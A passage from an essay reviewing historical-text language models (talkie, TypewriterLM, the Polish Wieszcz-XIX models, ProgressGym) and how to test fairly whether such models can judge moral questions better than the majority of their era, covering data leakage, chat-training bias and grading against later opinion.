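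It is also unclear how faithfully talkie represents its corpus. Underwood and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to real answers from period texts, compared with wrong or anachronistic answers. Talkie did best of the openly available models they scored this way. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text were not competitive with commercial ones, and the researchers conclude that no model yet represents the period fully persuasively. If talkie departs from the majority view in its corpus, it may simply be imitating the corpus badly.

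In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model they trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library collections. They tested its general ability and its knowledge of historical events but did not test its moral attitudes, so their work offers useful lessons about building such models but no evidence yet on that question.

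The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* only continue text and have had no chat training, so no modern model has shaped their output. The antisemitic passage about a tavern-keeper came from the middle-sized model. The largest continued the same phrase in the style of a demographer, with invented figures. Its text put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province that, according to the same text, had once had 82,000 Jews in all.

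To estimate how often prejudice appears when a prompt doesn't invite it, the author gave the largest model prompts that named no national, ethnic or religious group. About 12% of its 2,577 continuations mentioned one anyway. He read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, which is too few for a useful estimate. Five present-day language models scored a slightly different selection of about 300, and the share they labeled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Researchers who use one model to score moral verdicts could therefore get very different results depending on the model.

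### Later text that slips in

If a historical-text model gave a strikingly modern answer, the most obvious rival explanation would be leakage. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation in the United States. Luo and colleagues traced this to a library record that dated every volume of a long-running series to the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, so volumes from the 1960s or later could pass as eighteenth-century text. This is about the worst kind of leak for a moral test, because text about the civil rights movement is likely to include a later view of segregation along with the facts.

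To measure how much text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data, researchers asked several historical-text models about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. The released versions of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some further correct detail for at most 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. When the year was not required, the figure was 0.6% for TypewriterLM and 0.9% for talkie. In an earlier run, talkie had also dated the New Deal to 1933. These rates are low, but TypewriterLM met the stricter criterion for only 6.2% of the events before 1913. It retains little of its training text, so it probably retains little of any leaked text too.

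Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A date after the cutoff is plainly out of place, but an objection to segregation might not be. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented when the US Supreme Court allowed segregated railway carriages. If a model with a 1913 cutoff condemned segregation, its answer alone would not show whether it had learned to do so from Harlan or from a leaked volume of the 1960s.

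The Polish corpus shows how much work it takes to keep later text out. Excluding 3,733 documents reduced the number containing the word "Hitler" from 331 to zero, but a later check of one source still found translations and other works from after 1918. Such text probably makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole corpus. The largest model's ignorance of later events is reassuring, at least about facts. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

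A corpus can lean towards later views even if it contains no later documents. Evans observes that there is "a shadow of the future on past data", because people keep what they care about. If libraries have preserved and scanned abolitionist pamphlets more carefully than replies to them, a model trained on text up to 1850 could seem ahead of its time because of that later selection. Books can also be misdated. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, used a present-day language model to classify books by date. This adds no modern words to the corpus, but a wrong date could let a later book in.

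Chat training can also bring in modern values, as may have happened when a Claude model rated talkie's replies. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers, and people reviewed them. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself, which produced almost 288,000 more examples.

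This keeps out modern vocabulary but not necessarily modern preferences, because a present-day model also helped choose which examples to keep. The safest model for a moral test is therefore one without chat training. Researchers could measure the probability it assigns to each verdict, as Underwood and colleagues did with period answers.

### Predicting the next century's values

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a model can surpass its corpus. The researchers used text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to make two models for each century, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. These 18 models stand in for people of the time. In a task called PG-Predict, an algorithm learns the preferences of each century in turn from the smaller models and has to produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. The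 researchers measure values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions, such as not deceiving others and loyalty to one's group. A perfect score is 45.

They compared training on each century's current preferences with two ways of projecting those preferences forward. They also used two training methods. One learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the other first trains a separate model to score responses. The table gives the better of two variants in each case.

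| Values the algorithm aims for | Direct training | Training with a scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the current century | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| A first-order projection | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| A second-order projection | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The highest score came from following current values without making predictions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and some scores were low because training left the model unable to answer.

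The projections are also poorly suited to anticipating moral reform. The first-order method can strengthen the current century's preference between two responses but never reverse it. The researchers record each century's preference as +1 or −1, and according to the formula in their paper, the method draws a straight line through the last two centuries. If the preference was −1 and then +1, the line reaches +3 in the next century, which means a stronger preference for the same response. If both centuries agree, the line is flat.

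The second-order method fits a curve to preferences from three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. It can reverse a preference, sometimes for a bad reason. Suppose people accepted slavery in one century (−1) and rejected it in the next two (+1 and +1). The curve reaches −5 two centuries later, a strong prediction that people will accept slavery again.

ProgressGym has a more basic problem as a test of whether a model can surpass its corpus, because all 18 of its models began as versions of Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text. Further training on sixteenth-century books would not remove what a model had already learned about later moral change. The researchers also used another modern model to clean the old texts and put them into modern English. They concede that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. On some moral questions,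 the models for different centuries gave very similar answers, so an algorithm could match later centuries without changing its answers.

Qiu and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming a direction for moral progress, so their score measures closeness to later values, whatever those are. A high score could show that an algorithm had predicted moral change, but not that the change was an improvement.

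### What a failure would show

If TypewriterLM fails to condemn something that most of its corpus approves of, its text may not contain what a better answer needs, imitation may be the wrong way to find it, or the model may be too weak to reason about the question. On a set of difficult school science questions, most of which offer four choices, TypewriterLM scores 27.9%, barely better than guessing. Talkie scores 35.6%, and Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scores 51.6%. A human reader who understood so little would probably miss a moral argument too, so the failure alone wouldn't show that the corpus lacked one.

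Researchers could separate these explanations better by training models of several sizes on the same text. If larger models did better on questions that the era's majority got wrong, limited capacity would be at least part of the reason the small model failed. If they improved at science but not on those moral questions, the obstacle would more likely be the text or the training method. Larger models might even do worse, because they can imitate the majority more accurately. No result would prove a limit in principle, since a model larger than any tested might behave differently, but a lack of improvement across several sizes would be much better evidence of one than a single model's failure.

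A model of the same size trained on modern text would be another useful comparison. Underwood and colleagues tested a web-trained one from the talkie project. If the web-trained model could condemn a practice and give good reasons, talkie's size would not be what stops it from stating such an argument, though talkie might still be too small to work the argument out without having read it.

The three models in *Wieszcz-XIX* come close to the design needed. They have 47, 107 and 349 million parameters and were trained on the same text for the same number of steps. Their author trained each size only once, so chance differences between training runs could be mistaken for effects of size. He also checked neutral continuations for prejudice only in the largest model, so the study can't show whether size affects moral attitudes.

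Larger models also need more text, and the supply of old text is fixed. For the Polish models, training on the corpus a second time improved predictions about half as much as moving to the next size up. Evans suggests that a model trained on clean text from before 1900 could generate more text to train a better model. This would avoid leakage, but if the first model generated text at a low temperature, that text would contain less dissent than the original corpus.

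A large model's success would also be ambiguous, because larger models are better at recalling the small amount of later text that slips into the corpus. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding a known amount of later moral writing to a second copy of the corpus and training another model on it. If the added text made up 0.1% of the corpus and didn't change the model's verdicts, a smaller leak of similar writing would be unlikely to explain the original success.

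### A fair test

Researchers should choose the cutoff, the questions and the standard for a better answer before anyone sees the model's answers. The list should include questions on which the majority view in the corpus was right, questions on which it was wrong, and questions on which the dissenters were cranks. Without the first and third kinds, a model could get a high score just by contradicting the majority view. The list could also include a few questions that the corpus hardly discusses, such as, for a cutoff at the end of 1930, whether a hospital may sell its patients' records to advertisers.

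A fair test should include some questions on which following the trend leads to the wrong answer. Eugenics is the clearest example before 1930. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, many other states followed, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Many supporters of eugenics considered themselves progressive reformers. A model that extrapolated the trend would have predicted wider acceptance of sterilisation, while one that rejected every reform would also have rejected votes for women. To do well on both questions, a model would need to distinguish between the two reforms.

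The next step is to measure how much dissent the corpus contains on each question. If readers find 20 dissenting passages in a random sample of 200 about sterilisation, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%. They should count authors as well as passages, because a popular book in many editions can supply many passages from one dissenter. Modern models can help find the passages without contaminating the test, as long as their output stays out of the training text. People should check the results, given how much the automated judges of the Polish models disagreed.

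A fair test then needs to compare the model with the majority, with random departures from the majority, and with the best dissenters. In the earlier example, an era's majority is right about 90 of 100 moral questions. Suppose 5% of the text dissents on each of those 90 questions and 30% on each of the other 10. A model that answers each question once, with probabilities matching each view's share of the text, departs from the majority on an average of 7.5 questions, making 4.5 mistakes and 3 improvements.

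That is a success rate of 40%, although the model has used no judgment. If the departures were spread evenly over the 100 questions, only 10% would be improvements. The random comparison must therefore distribute its departures in proportion to the dissent on each question. Otherwise, a model that merely copies the corpus will seem to have moral insight.

Even departures that are better than random may not make the model better than its era overall. If it departs from the majority on 12 questions and is right on five of them, it gets 88 right in total, two fewer than the majority. If it is right on seven, it gets 92. On yes-or-no questions like these, the model does better than the majority only if more than half of its departures are correct.

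The best dissenters set a higher standard, but they are different people on different questions. G. K. Chesterton attacked eugenics in a 1922 book but opposed votes for women. Bertrand Russell stood for Parliament in 1907 as a women's suffrage candidate, but in 1929 he argued for sterilising people he called mentally defective. A model whose answers matched Chesterton's on eugenics and Russell's on women's suffrage would do better on these two questions than either man, though neither answer would be new.

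The last step is to remove some of the dissent and retrain the model. The table shows how often three hypothetical models might condemn a practice, at temperature 1, as more dissent is removed from their training text.

| Dissent left in the text | Copies the text | Picks out better dissent | Works out the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 5% | 60% | 70% |
| 1% | 1% | 30% | 70% |
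| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Nobody could tell from the first row alone whether a model had found the better view in its training text or reasoned its way to it. The last row would distinguish the two, because a model that still condemned the practice after all the dissent was removed would have reached a view that no author in its training text stated. That is the most demanding of the five achievements described at the start.

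Removing all dissent would be difficult because people who defend a practice often quote its critics. Deleting whole books would also remove premises the model might have used to work out that the practice is wrong. Researchers should therefore train a control model on a corpus with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, and train each version several times to allow for chance.

Retraining a model as large as talkie this often would be expensive, but the largest Polish model cost only about $67 to train. Evans suggests training a model once on the text that all versions share, then continuing from that point with different additions, such as text with and without the dissent. This could reduce the cost of training several versions of a larger model.

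### Is later opinion better opinion?

This test grades answers mainly by what people came to believe afterwards, and later opinion can be worse. Many Black men in the American South voted in the years around 1870. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern states took the vote away from most of them, with wide support among white voters. If researchers in 1908 had tested a model trained on text up to 1870 against the opinion of their own day, it might have lost marks for defending Black men's right to vote. A model trained on text up to 1900 might also have lost marks in 1927 for opposing compulsory sterilisation. People in 2026 who grade a model trained on text up to 1930 can't simply assume that their own opinions are better than earlier ones.

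One reply is to grade against several later dates and give more weight to changes that last, which guards against short-lived fashions. Support for compulsory sterilisation, for example, was strong in 1927 but had largely collapsed half a century later. Durability can't be enough by itself, though, because acceptance of slavery lasted for thousands of years.

A better reply is to ask why opinion changed. A change deserves more trust if it followed the correction of a factual error, or if the people affected by a practice gained a say in it. Support for eugenics relied on claims about the inheritance of "feeble-mindedness" that later research discredited. Taking the vote from Black men clearly fails the second condition, because it removed the people it harmed from the decision. With these conditions, researchers could count some later changes as improvements and others as setbacks without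 assuming that opinion always improves over time. The conditions are themselves moral judgments, but many people in 1850 already accepted that nobody should be the judge in their own case.

For some questions, researchers could replace later opinion with the consistency checks described earlier, such as Frederick Douglass's comparison of the two slave trades. These checks cover fewer questions, though, and don't determine which of the conflicting beliefs to give up.

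Someone who rejects later opinion even as evidence needs another reason to call the abolition of slavery an improvement. Nearly everyone thinks it was one, and many would give reasons that don't depend on which view came later. The objection is therefore weak for questions like slavery and much stronger for questions people still dispute, which researchers could leave out or score separately.

If models trained by the same method picked out the better dissenters at cutoffs of 1850, 1900 and 1930, and resisted eugenics, that would be some reason to take a model's dissent seriously in 2026. But researchers can only test the method on mistakes that people have since recognised. Those may have been easier to see through than the ones that remain, and the test can't include a mistake that every later generation has also made.
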